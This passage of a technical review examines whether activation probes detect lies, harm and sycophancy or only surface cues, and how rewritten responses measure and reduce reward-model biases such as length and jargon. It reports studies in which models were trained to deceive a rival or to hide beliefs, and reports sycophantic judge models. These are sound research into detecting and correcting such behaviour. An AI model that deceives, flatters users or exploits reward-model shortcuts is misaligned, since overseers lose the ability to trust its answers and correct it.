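The Gemma 4 results also show that a probe can do well on the confounder tests and still be misled. The Cooney probe scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 when both answers followed the persona prompt. Either the tests are too mild to show how those features affect the probe in a full persona, or some other feature misleads it. Probes trained the same way can also pick up different features in different models. On compliance, the Cooney probe scored 0.141 on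 Llama, 0.625 on Gemma 3 and 0.990 on Gemma 4, so a developer would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

### When two labels always agree

In the persona data, several features change together. Jayabahu studied a simpler case with only two competing labels. A system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1. The model should report it correctly to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. Each trial uses a new pair of letters as a code for 0 and 1, so the letter the model produces does not reveal the bit.

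Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it deceived the rival every time. A truth probe fitted only to conversations with allies scored 0.006 on conversations with rivals, averaged over three training runs. A probe fitted to both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. The second result shows that the true bit could still be read from the activations, so the first does not by itself show that the model had learned to hide the truth. The low score reflects the perfect aliasing described earlier, since the true bit and the prescribed answer are the same in conversations with allies.

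The second probe had about twice as many training examples, including labelled lies, so separating the two labels may not account for the whole improvement. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may just detect a copy of it. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers, a probe fitted to both kinds of conversation still reached 1.000 in one instructed model, but only in later layers. Jayabahu did not manage to train a model to deceive reliably on that version.

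Perfect aliasing does not always invert a probe. Two reward-trained models gave rivals the same value regardless of the bit, and their ally-fitted probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 on rivals. Small changes can determine whether a probe inverts. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B 14 variants of the instruction to deceive. For one variant, a probe refitted to it scored 0.080 on rivals, while a probe fitted to a different prompt scored 0.986 on the same conversations. Both probes were perfect on allies, so no check on honest conversations could have told them apart.

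Fitting a probe to both kinds of conversation requires labelled lies, which a developer may not have if nobody has caught the model lying. The questions that require a false answer partly avoid this problem, because the researchers write both answers themselves, but the resulting probe may not work on lies that the model chooses to tell.

### What counts as a lie?

Some of these failures may depend on how researchers define a lie. A common definition is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, but it is unclear whose beliefs count when a model plays a character. Von Klinski and colleagues use the beliefs of the default assistant, which they establish by asking each question five times without a persona. Under this definition, a model playing a flat-earther counts as lying when it says the Earth is flat. They defend this choice on safety grounds, because users see the same false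 claim whatever the reason for it.

Other studies use different definitions. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was told to deceive and wrongly answered a question it otherwise gets right. Gupta and colleagues label sarcasm and party games as honest because nobody means to mislead, but von Klinski and colleagues count a sarcastic falsehood as a lie if it contradicts the assistant's belief. No probe can satisfy both definitions, so the high rates on sarcasm may show only that a probe detects falsehood instead of intent. Marks and Tegmark exclude both deception and compliance with requests for wrong answers from their definition of truth.

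A defender of the Cooney probe could cite this disagreement. The probe uses activations from the model's answer to "Did you lie?", and a flat-earther who has just called the Earth round has lied by his own beliefs. Under the shared persona prompt, labeling answers by the character's beliefs reverses every label, so the probe's score rises from 0.328 to 0.672 on Llama and from 0.171 to 0.829 on Gemma 4.

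But the results under separate prompts count against this defence. With those prompts, the assistant and the character each say what they believe, so a detector of statements that contradict the speaker's own beliefs should find no difference between them. The table compares some idealised detectors with the actual results, still using the default assistant's beliefs as the standard of truth.

| Detector | Each answer under its own prompt | Both under persona prompt |
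|---|---|---|
| Ideal, assistant's beliefs | 1 | 1 |
| Ideal, speaker's beliefs | about 0.5 | 0 |
| Persona prompt only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Goldowsky-Dill RepE, Llama | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Cooney, Llama | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Cooney, Gemma 4 | 1.000 | 0.171 |

Neither definition of lying fits the three results. The Goldowsky-Dill RepE probe comes closest to detecting the persona prompt. The Cooney probe behaves more like a mixture, since persona prompts lower its honesty score and out-of-character answers lower it further. Its score could still be useful for some purposes.

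The compliance test is even harder to explain away, because it involves no rival belief about arithmetic and no definition of lying makes (13) a less honest answer to 7 + 6 than [11]. Similarly, neither "Banana" nor "Shed" is a true statement about a film review. In these cases the probes respond to a spurious feature, even if the persona and sarcasm results depend partly on how lying is defined.

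*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hide a belief. These beliefs were less open to dispute because the study checked each one in the model's written reasoning and on further tasks. All the detectors based on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on lies told in response to a prompt, though the probe that uses the "Did you lie?" question kept the most signal. Only an LLM judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison favours the judge, because the study selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. But role-play cannot explain the probes' poor results, since these models said the opposite of what they had shown they believed.

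## Can a word-counting classifier match a probe?

A probe can use anything a language model's activations encode about a text, but sometimes the words alone are enough to classify it. If the dishonest answers in a dataset use "definitely" more often than the honest ones, a probe can score well by detecting that word. To test for this, researchers train a second classifier on word counts alone, with the same labels and the same train-test split. The gap between the two scores shows how much the activations add on that dataset.

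Suppose the training data are one harmful request, "How do I pick a lock", and one harmless request, "How do I bake a cake". An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "lock" is a unigram and "a lock" is a bigram. Naive Bayes, one of the simplest classifiers, counts how often each n-gram occurs in each class and treats the n-grams as independent:

P(harmful | text) ∝ P(harmful) × the product of P(word | harmful) over all words in the text.

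Each request has six words, and together they contain eight different words. Adding 1 to every count, so that no word has a probability of zero, gives "pick" a probability of 2/14 in the harmful class and 1/14 in the harmless class. "Lock" has the same 2 to 1 ratio, and the words that both requests share cancel out. If the classifier ignores words it has no counts for, it gives "How do I pick a lock for my shed" odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, of being harmful, even if the writer wants help choosing a lock to buy.

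TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency) is a way of weighting the counts before a classifier uses them. In its basic form, the weight is

count in the text × log(number of texts / number of texts containing the word).

"How" occurs in both requests, so its weight is log(2/2) = 0, while "lock" has a weight of log 2, or about 0.69. A linear classifier can learn from these weights as a linear probe learns from activations.

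### Control tasks

An earlier check measured how much a probe can memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to identify each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined

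selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 per cent on the control task, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3 and 92.8 per cent, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's accuracy on the real task is weaker evidence that ELMo represents grammar, because the network could have memorised most of the answers.

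*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that representations contain no information relevant to random labels. The labels are random but fixed for each word, so activations that identify the word contain most of what a probe needs to predict its label.

Researchers can also design control labels to test for a particular confounder. The probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) predict whether an internal state from a chain of reasoning will recover the answer when patched into another run. Early states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which leaves the position cue intact. The real probes beat this control by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B.

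Shuffling all the labels is a much weaker check than training a word-counting classifier. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe trained on activations sorted descriptions into ten emotions with 63.6 per cent accuracy. This was 53 points higher than the same probe trained on shuffled labels, which scored 10.6 per cent, but only 9 points higher than a TF-IDF classifier, which scored 54.6 per cent.

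### Probes for harmful requests

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known comparison of safety probes with a word-counting baseline. The probes classified requests as harmful or harmless from the final layer's activation at the last token. Each training set combined one collection of harmful requests with one of harmless requests. On held-out requests from the same collections, the probes' accuracy exceeded 98 per cent for every model. A naive Bayes classifier using n-grams reached 84 to 100 per cent, mostly above 95.

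In data like these, the label also identifies which collection a request came from. Any difference in phrasing that distinguishes the two collections therefore predicts the label as well as harm does. This is the same perfect aliasing described earlier for lies and instructions.

Wang and colleagues then tested the probes on new datasets. The table gives the percentage accuracy of some of the probes, all trained with harmless requests from the Alpaca dataset. Dolly contains harmless requests, and HarmBench and AdvBench contain harmful ones.

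| Model | Source of harmful training requests | Familiar data | Dolly | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5 | 86.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 94.2 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0 | 79.2 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4 | 89.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

The probes classified most unfamiliar requests as harmless, whatever their content. A badly placed threshold could be part of the problem, since each new collection contains only one class and accuracy on it depends heavily on the threshold. The first probe in the table flagged 29 per cent of HarmBench and 14 per cent of Dolly, so it could still distinguish them to some extent. The last one flagged 10 per cent of the harmless requests and none of HarmBench, which a misplaced threshold can't explain by itself.

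To separate content from form, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless requests as harmful. When GPT-4o also reworded the harmless versions, the probes classified 83 to 100 per cent of them correctly.

The result for the unreworded versions is strong evidence that form matters, because the probes mostly still called them harmful even though the harmful content was gone. The recovery after rewording is harder to interpret. These probes tend to call unfamiliar text harmless, so rewording could produce the right answer just by making the text unfamiliar. Rewording the harmful originals too would have tested this. Individual words also affected the probes, which raised false alarms on 40 to 80 per cent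 of harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, such as "How to kill a Python process".

Changing the layer or the type of classifier did not solve the problem, and Wang and colleagues conclude that probing inherently learns superficial patterns. This conclusion goes further than their evidence, because the source of a request revealed its label in all of their training sets. The language models themselves could recognise the harm, since they classified the requests with 96.5 to 100 per cent accuracy when asked directly.

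With better training data, a probe can outperform a word-counting classifier. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) describes probes that detect whether a conversation has serious consequences. Its training set contains generated high-stakes and low-stakes texts, deliberately varied in language, length, tone and prompt style. On six other datasets, a probe on Llama 3.3 70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916 and did far better than a TF-IDF classifier trained on the same generated texts.

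### Taking away the keywords

A word-counting classifier that depends on a few telltale words should score lower when those words are missing. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, tested this in two ways. In the keyword-holdout test, they removed every test example that contained any of the 50 words most useful to the TF-IDF classifier. In the matched test, they chose equal numbers of positive and negative examples with similar vocabulary.

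They used labels to train the probes on Qwen 2.5 7B, then transferred them to a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model using a mapping fitted on unlabelled text. The table gives AUROCs for the transferred probes and for TF-IDF classifiers trained on all the available labels.

| Concept | Classifier | Standard test | Keywords held out | Vocabulary matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | TF-IDF | 0.904 | 0.751 | 0.706 |
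| Toxicity | Probe | 0.951 | 0.969 | 0.852 |
| Sentiment | TF-IDF | 0.845 | 0.702 | 0.831 |
| Sentiment | Probe | 0.966 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| Moderation | TF-IDF | 0.867 | 0.784 | 0.725 |
| Moderation | Probe | 0.836 | 0.907 | 0.767 |
| Jailbreaking | TF-IDF | 0.982 | – | 0.828 |
| Jailbreaking | Probe | 0.934 | – | 0.778 |

On the standard test, the word-counting classifier (TF-IDF) beat the probe for moderation and jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules). Without the keywords, TF-IDF lost between 8 and 15 points, while the probes lost at most 2. But Lee and Kondor chose the keywords by their value to TF-IDF, so the test was bound to lower its score more. An equivalent test against the probe would remove the examples it classifies most easily.

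The matched test is fairer, and the probes' scores also fell on it, by 10 points for toxicity and 16 for jailbreaking. The probes may have relied partly on vocabulary, or the matched examples may be harder. TF-IDF still scored higher on jailbreaking, but this may be due to the transfer, since the original probe scored 0.974 on the standard test. The keyword-holdout test was impossible for jailbreaking because every positive test example contained at least one of the 50 words. It is therefore unclear what detecting the concept without the vocabulary would mean for that dataset.

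*Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, 2026) compared word-counting classifiers with probes on a task where obvious wording should help less. The probes use the internal state of an existing safety classifier to estimate whether its verdict conflicts with an LLM judge's application of a written policy. The system then reverses verdicts that are probably wrong. The main measure is the share of the safety classifier's missed unsafe exchanges that the reversals catch.

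Across three safety classifiers and two datasets, the probes caught 29.1% to 80.6%, while a TF-IDF model with the same labels, splits and threshold caught 6.6% to 55.8%. The probe led by at least 21.6 percentage points in every combination of classifier and dataset, although the overall ranges overlap.

This is consistent with the results on harmful requests, because the safety classifiers had already processed the text of these exchanges and let them through, so the exchanges probably lacked the most obvious warning signs. Sandoval and Topcu note that they adapted the n-gram test to a different target. The comparison may also favour the probe somewhat, because they left the text model's regularisation (the penalty on large weights) at its default setting. The share caught is also not enough to compare the methods, since a method can raise it by blocking more harmless exchanges.

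### What a tie or a gap can establish

A probe and a word counter can have the same accuracy while using different cues. If one is right 98 per cent of the time and the other 97 per cent, they can disagree on at most 5 per cent of the examples, however differently they work. Suppose every harmful request in a dataset names a weapon and no harmless one does. A classifier that looks for weapon names and one that recognises an intention to hurt someone will then both be perfect. The dataset can't distinguish the two explanations, so the probe's score is no evidence that it recognises intent. To find out which cues the probe uses, researchers need examples on which the cues give different answers, such as the question about the Python process.

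Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) draw the stronger conclusion in *PARALLAX*. They compare each detector of hallucinations, a model's confident errors, with a score based on the TF-IDF similarity of the correct and hallucinated answers. If a detector does about as well as this score, they attribute its success to the surface differences that the score measures. The score had an AUROC of 0.98 on HaluEval, a benchmark whose prompts contain both answers. That is a good reason to stop using HaluEval as evidence for such detectors, but it doesn't show how any of them works.

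On HaluBench, where the model answers freely, the text score was at chance, while two supervised probes reached about 0.91. This is better evidence for the probes, but the text score is a weak baseline because it doesn't learn from the labels. A TF-IDF classifier trained on HaluBench might do well if, for example, errors were more common on some topics. On a third benchmark, RAGTruth, none of the 22 detection methods did significantly better than chance.

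A probe that beats word counts may still not be detecting the intended concept. Activations also reflect word order, how likely the text is and whether it follows an instruction. The last two have already confounded honesty probes. Activations also tend to be similar for synonyms, so a probe that had learned only to detect insulting words could pass a keyword-holdout test by responding to insults absent from its training data.

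Stronger text baselines can rule out some of these explanations. In *Structured but Silent* (2026), probes on Llama 3.1 8B predicted which capabilities a request calls for. They were right on 79.1 per cent of 220 requests with misleading wording. Classifiers using word counts, n-grams or sentence embeddings (vectors meant to capture a sentence's meaning) all scored about 62 per cent. Since the embeddings did no better than the word counts, recognising synonyms probably doesn't explain the probes' lead.

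The baseline should also be given the same text as the model. The probes in *Why2Speak* (2026) predict whether a model will decide to intervene. They beat a TF-IDF classifier modestly before the model reasoned and substantially afterwards, but the classifier used only the original input. Some of the later gain could come from words in the reasoning, which a text classifier could also have used.

### Text baselines for honesty probes

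Few studies of honesty or deception probes report a word-counting baseline, and the usual training data make it easy to choose an uninformative one. In the paired data described earlier, each statement appears with both an honest and a dishonest instruction, so a word-counting classifier must score at chance if it is given only the statement, but can score perfectly if it is also given the instruction.

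*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* offers the closest comparison for lies. It trained small neural networks to detect lies by four language models, first from the reply alone, then with word probabilities and hidden layers as well. Access to one hidden layer improved detection the most, and further layers added little. More access did not always help with types of lie absent from training.

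Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, studied sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users at the expense of truth, in conversations where a user pushes back and the model either gives in or holds its position. Their probes had AUROCs of 0.91 to 0.98 on the kind of sycophancy they were trained on. The researchers balanced the average length of the two classes but acknowledge that other subtle differences probably remain. A word-counting classifier could do well here without exposing a flaw in the probes, because the study defines sycophancy as explicit agreement with the user, so words of agreement are part of what the probes should detect. Those words would be a spurious feature if the probes were meant to detect whether the model believes what it says.

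*Tells of a Lying Machine* (2026) provides a negative control from Werewolf, a game in which some players must hide their role. Classifiers based on word counts could distinguish players' roles by their speech, but they did at least as well at separating villagers from special roles on the same side, two groups that do not differ in deception. The classifiers had evidently learned how different roles talk. In a separate test, they were 95.9 per cent accurate on their training statements and 52.7 per cent accurate on statements by other language models. The first figure is inflated because it comes from training data, but the second suggests that much of what they learned was the style of a particular model.

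## What do rewritten responses reveal, and can they retrain the model?

A word-counting classifier can show that a dataset contains a shortcut, but not whether a model uses it. To test whether a reward model does, researchers change one feature of a response and have the reward model score the new version. Bold text is easy to remove because a script can delete the markup without changing the words. Changing length, tone or complexity requires rewriting the response, usually with another language model, and that model usually changes other things too.

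### The average treatment effect

The goal is to estimate the average treatment effect defined earlier, the average change in reward when a response gains the feature and nothing else about it changes. A dataset contains only one version of each response, so the naive estimate compares the average scores of responses with and without the feature. That comparison also includes the effects of any other differences between the two groups.

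Reber and colleagues also distinguish a feature's effect among responses that already have it from its effect among those that lack it, and find that the two can differ substantially. A developer who worries that a policy will pad short answers needs to know the effect of lengthening short answers, which may differ from the effect of shortening long ones.

### Rewriting twice

Their method, RATE (Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator), has three steps.

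1. GPT-4o rewrites a response to add or remove the feature, with an instruction to change nothing else.
2. GPT-4o rewrites the result to reverse the change.
3. The estimate is the score of whichever rewrite has the feature minus the score of the one that lacks it.

The final subtraction compares two rewrites and leaves out the original response. GPT-4o corrects typos even when nobody asks it to, so an original and its rewrite can differ in spelling as well as in the feature. Comparing two rewrites avoids this difference because both have had their typos corrected.

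Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews. The feature they chose was whether a review starts with a vowel, which should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that start with a vowel, then scored all the reviews with FsfairX. The table shows two of the reviews, the first with typos in 30 per cent of its words.

| Original review | Original score | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Single-rewrite estimate | RATE estimate |
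|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 | −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0 | −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 | −5.2 − (−5.2) = 0 | −5.2 − (−5.1) = −0.1 |

The naive estimate from these two reviews is −7.6 − (−5.2) = −2.4. Comparing each original with its first rewrite gives an average of −1.0, most of which still comes from the typos. RATE gives −0.05. On the full dataset, the naive and single-rewrite estimates grew more negative as the researchers added more typos, while the RATE estimate stayed near zero.

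The correction can be large on ordinary text too. The paper lists the scores that ArmoRM gave to eight randomly chosen forum answers and to rewrites that changed their length. Comparing the originals with the first rewrites gives an average length effect of +0.019, but comparing the two rewrites gives +0.002. One answer, a lower-case post about shooting games, scored 0.117 as written, 0.155 after GPT-4o lengthened it and 0.147 after GPT-4o shortened it again. Most of the gain seems to have come from tidier prose, unless the shortened version was still much longer than the original. Eight answers are too few to estimate ArmoRM's length bias, but they show how easily comparing an original with its rewrite can exaggerate it.

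### When the errors don't cancel

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE is correct on average under two assumptions. The first is that the unwanted changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite. For example, GPT-4o may correct typos, but it must be equally likely to do so whether it is making a review positive or negative.

One of the paper's samples seems to break this assumption. Asked to make a description of a criminal-justice degree negative, GPT-4o changed what the degree is "able to" do into what it is "unable to" do. The score fell from 0.107 to 0.039, then returned to 0.109 when GPT-4o made the text positive again. RATE counts the whole 0.070 difference as an effect of sentiment, although the rewrite also reversed a factual claim. Rewriting twice cannot cancel that reversal, because it occurs in only one direction.

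The second assumption is additivity, which means that the unwanted changes shift the reward by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for extra length in clean prose but nothing in prose full of typos. GPT-4o cleans up both rewrites, so RATE would report an effect of 0.5 even for a dataset of typo-filled responses, where the true effect is zero.

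Researchers can partly check an estimate by varying how strongly the feature correlates with another property in the test data. If the estimate changes with the correlation, some of its errors have not cancelled. RATE passed this check for typos, and for length when a sentiment classifier was used as the reward model. However, the check covers only the properties researchers think to vary.

On several leading reward models, the naive method gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of naive evaluation. This fits with Fein and colleagues' results, where correlations fell when they compared responses within prompts instead of pooling them. But RATE measured the kind of lengthening GPT-4o does on request, and Fein and colleagues found sizeable penalties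 when they padded mathematics solutions to nearly three times their length.

OffsetBias-RM was designed to correct several biases of FsfairX, including length bias. By RATE's estimates, it reduced length bias less than it first appeared to, and it may have started to penalise complexity.

### Flattery, fluff and fog

A feature that affects reward is not necessarily a mistake by the model, since people may like the feature too. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) therefore showed rewritten pairs to both people and models. They studied five features: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each, they wrote or collected 100 questions, had GPT-4o answer them, and used RATE's double rewrite to produce versions with more and less of the feature. Three annotators compared each pair, and the majority choice counted as the human preference.

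The table gives the average results for four reward models, all trained on Skywork preference data.

| Feature | Reward models prefer the version with more of it (%) | People prefer it (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5 | about the same |
| Vagueness | about 61 | much lower |
| Length | 60.1 | 33.7 |
| Jargon | 47.5 | 20.9 |
| Sycophancy | slightly below people | about 50 |

The reward models' strongest preference in the table is for structure, and it is the one preference that people share. The reward models look almost neutral on jargon, but people clearly dislike it. Three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also chose the sycophantic version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time.

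Bharadwaj and colleagues also counted how often the models disagreed with the human majority on individual pairs, which they call miscalibration. It averaged 39.4 per cent across the five features and exceeded 50 per cent for jargon and vagueness. For jargon, independent choices made at the rates in the table would disagree about 49 per cent of the time, so the reward models' choices on those pairs evidently did not help predict people's.

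But the human votes were noisy. The study scores agreement as 100 per cent when all three annotators choose the same response and 67 per cent when only two do, so three people choosing at random would average 75 per cent, ignoring ties. Annotators averaged 71.9 per cent on length and 74.1 per cent on sycophancy. For these two features, a reward model's disagreement with the majority on a particular pair is therefore weak evidence against the model. Agreement was highest on vagueness, at 85.7 per cent, but the researchers cast those votes themselves because the questions were technical.

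The structure pairs are also in doubt, because the appendix prints the sycophancy instruction where the instruction to remove structure should be. This is probably a copying error, but if GPT-4o did receive the sycophancy instruction, the pairs did not isolate structure.

Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of the Skywork training pairs to see where the models' preferences came from. When only one response was structured, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent, a small imbalance that may have led the models to score jargon more favourably than people do.

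### Retraining on rewritten pairs

Adding such rewrites to the training data is called counterfactual data augmentation. Bharadwaj and colleagues took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and kept the chosen response as the winner. For each feature, 500 to 1,000 of these pairs were enough to change the reward models considerably.

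| Feature | Change in preference for the feature (points) | Change in disagreement with people (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

All five preferences fell, but agreement with people clearly improved only for vagueness and jargon. RewardBench scores barely changed. When the researchers trained on length, jargon and vagueness together in a further run, the preference for jargon fell to just over 23 per cent, close to the human rate of 20.9 per cent. The preference for length fell to 45.2 per cent, still above the human rate of 33.7 per cent.

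The labels explain the worse results for structure and sycophancy. In every new pair, only the losing response has the feature, so the reward model can lower its loss by penalising the feature everywhere. That helps if the model rewards the feature more than people do. But the reward models already rewarded structure about as much as people did and sycophancy slightly less, so after training they rewarded both too little. A developer who wants a reward model to ignore a feature needs pairs in which the feature doesn't predict the winner.

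### Ties

Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, propose pairs of this kind, which they call ties. A tie contains two responses of equal quality that differ in spurious features, and each response wins half the time. If m is the score difference, the loss on a tie is

−½ [log σ(m) + log σ(−m)],

which is smallest when m = 0.

Adding a tie between two correct answers of different lengths would resolve the ambiguity in the invented reward models described earlier, where *a* points for correctness and *b* points per 100 tokens fitted the data equally well whenever *a* + 2*b* = 2. If the tied answers differ by 200 tokens, their scores differ by *m* = 2*b*, and the loss on the tie is 1.13 when *b* is 1, 0.81 when *b* is 0.5 and 0.69 when *b* is 0. The best fit to all the pairs is then *b* = 0 and *a* = 2, so the reward model scores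 only correctness.

Moya and colleagues analyse direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. In a simplified linear version of DPO, they prove that a spurious feature generally gains weight if preferred responses have more of it on average, or if it correlates with real quality. Adding more pairs from the same source doesn't remove either cause. Adding tied pairs reduces the weight, and in experiments with language models it did so without lowering accuracy on familiar data.

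Some ties help more than others. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) shows that how strongly a tie affects the model in training is proportional to tanh(m/2), where m is the difference between the model's scores for the two responses. This value is 0 when the scores are equal, about 0.10 at a difference of 0.2, and 0.76 at a difference of 2. Choosing the ties with the largest differences gave reductions comparable to random selection while using fewer ties.

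Training on some ties can even increase reliance on spurious features. For example, if the model scores a long plain response higher than a short one with bold text, training on the pair as a tie lowers the weight on length but raises the weight on bold text. If real pairs differ more in bold text than in length, spurious features could then affect the scores more than before.

The method also depends on knowing that two responses are equally good. A commenter on the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* pointed out that developers can't observe quality directly and have to rely on careful but imperfect judgments. The reply was that ties can't correct errors in those judgments, but they still reduce the influence of features that mislead only quick judgments.

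### Other ways of holding something fixed

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) builds one set of response pairs that differ in length but not content, and another in which the responses are equally long but one has worse content. If matching the lengths of two responses reverses a model's preference, the paper treats the original preference as length bias and trains on the reversed label. The new label therefore comes from a model, and no person has compared the two texts at equal length.

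They tested their reward models on Chatbot Arena pairs in which people had preferred a much shorter response. Accuracy rose from 24.9 to 49.3 per cent. This removed a strong bias, but random guessing would score 50 per cent. The result therefore does not show that the reward model had learned to judge content. A policy trained on the new scores won more comparisons, with responses about half as long. Better judgment of content could explain the wins, but Singhal and colleagues found that even a reward based only on length could improve a policy's win rate.

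*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) starts instead from the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as accuracy or relevance. An LLM lists these attributes for a given question, then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The rewrite is meant to leave the other attributes unchanged, but the researchers acknowledge that spurious features may change too. They therefore also place pairs of answers under an unrelated question, to which neither answer is relevant, and label each pair a tie.

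This approach doesn't require developers to list the spurious features in advance. It improved average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 points. How much the unrelated questions contribute to that gain is less clear, since a reward model could learn to give all irrelevant answers the same low score and still favour long answers among relevant ones.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, avoid rewriting responses because they consider it very hard to produce, say, a 50-token counterpart of a 100-token response. They want the reward to stay the same if only the spurious feature changes, a property called counterfactual invariance. In place of rewrites, they group responses by the feature and penalise differences between the groups' score distributions.

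Under their assumptions, equal distributions are necessary for invariance, but they are not sufficient. A reward model could add a point for length to half the responses and subtract one from the other half, and the distributions might still match. The penalty can also remove a legitimate difference if longer answers really are better. A second version of the penalty reduces this risk by comparing chosen responses only with other chosen responses, and rejected responses only with other rejected ones.

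In one experiment, the phrase "Yes, you are right." began the chosen response in 80 per cent of training pairs and the rejected response in the other 20 per cent. After training with an ordinary reward model, for 92.67 per cent of test prompts the policy used the phrase in all 50 sampled responses. The second version of the penalty cut this to 19.78 per cent. The user's suggested answer was correct in these prompts, so the experiment shows control over a stock phrase more than resistance to agreeing with a user's mistakes. The same version lowered accuracy at classifying film reviews from about 74 to 59 per cent but raised it on restaurant reviews.

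Some reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) lengthened the steps of mathematical solutions without changing their logic, either by repeating them or by having DeepSeek reword them at greater length. The longer steps received higher scores. They correct the scores with a length penalty and a second network that estimates the part of the score due to length. They train this network together with the reward model so that the corrected scores depend less on length.

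To test it, they had reward models choose among 16 solutions to each problem, eight originals and eight lengthened copies. On MATH500, a set of competition problems, accuracy with solutions from Llama 3 70B rose from 44.8 to 49.2 per cent. The average length of the chosen solution fell from 556 to 313 tokens, though the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary use, without the lengthened copies. The length penalty alone left accuracy at 44.8 per cent.

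### The rewriting model's own style

One objection to all methods that use rewrites is that the rewriting model has its own style. RATE deals with this by comparing two rewrites, but training pairs often contain one original and one rewrite. From those pairs, the reward model can learn to favor or penalize the rewriter's style, depending on which response is labeled as preferred.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' training pairs, the losing response is always a rewrite by GPT-4o and the winner is an original. A reward model could therefore lower its loss by penalising GPT-4o's style instead of, say, jargon. This probably doesn't explain the improvement, because GPT-4o wrote both responses in each test pair, so a penalty on its style would mostly cancel out. The penalty could still affect scores outside the test pairs. Kim and colleagues' fixed-length pairs have the same weakness, because the degraded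 rewrite always loses to the original.

Srivastava and colleagues partly avoid teaching the reward model to judge responses by the rewriting model's style, because an improved rewrite beats the original and a worsened one loses to it. Ties are safer because when an original and its rewrite each win half the time, training discourages the reward model from using that style, along with the other differences between them.

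### Features that are part of the content

For some features, it may be impossible to write two responses that differ only in that feature. A vague answer, for example, contains less specific information than a precise one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* explicitly instructs GPT-4o to touch on more topics without detail in the vague version and to go deeper into one topic in the precise version. A reward model that ignored this difference would ignore part of the answer's quality.

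Other features, such as sentiment, make no sense for certain texts. Reber and colleagues had GPT-4o change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back, and the question became whether the clothes should be "annoyingly the same size". They excluded datasets where this happened often.

A longer rewrite may add content, such as an example or a caveat, or it may only repeat what the response already said. An instruction to repeat existing points without adding facts isolates the effect of padding better, but the conclusion then applies only to padding, which may have little in common with the extra length in ordinary responses.

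Comparing models with people on the same pairs avoids part of this difficulty. GPT-4o may have changed other things when it added jargon, but the annotators and the reward models saw the same two texts, and the reward models chose the version with jargon more than twice as often as the annotators did. That gap exists even if the rewrites were imperfect, but it can be attributed to jargon alone only if GPT-4o changed nothing else.

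## Can statistics separate presentation from content?

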